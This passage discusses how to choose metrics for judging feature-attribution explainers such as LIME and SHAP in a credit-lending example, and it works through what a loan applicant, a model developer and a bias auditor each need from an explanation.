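An *applicant* sees only the four reasons on the notice, so the measure covers only those four. If the applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, the measure should instead test how well the notice answers that question. B's notice includes loan size, which the applicant can change quickly, while the correct notice leaves it out. A lender could put changeable features in a separate section and test it with counterfactual simulation, by asking people which change would raise the score. The results for LIME and SHAP suggest that the best explainer for this purpose may not be the best one for listing reasons.

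A *developer* may read the whole list and can run further checks, so top-weighting is of little use. Order errors at several depths show where the list goes wrong, and value errors show whether the sizes are right too. From these errors, the developer in the credit example would learn to trust A for the main features and B for the order of the small ones. Chen, Johnson and colleagues' test with planted errors is closest to the developer's actual work, but it takes the most effort to set up.

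A bias auditor looks up postcode by name, so neither nDCG nor top-k overlap is much use. Explainer B is better for this task because it gets postcode's attribution right, even though it ranks postcode last. If the auditor has only printed notices to work from, recall of critical features matters, and the correct list fails on that metric because postcode is not among its top features.
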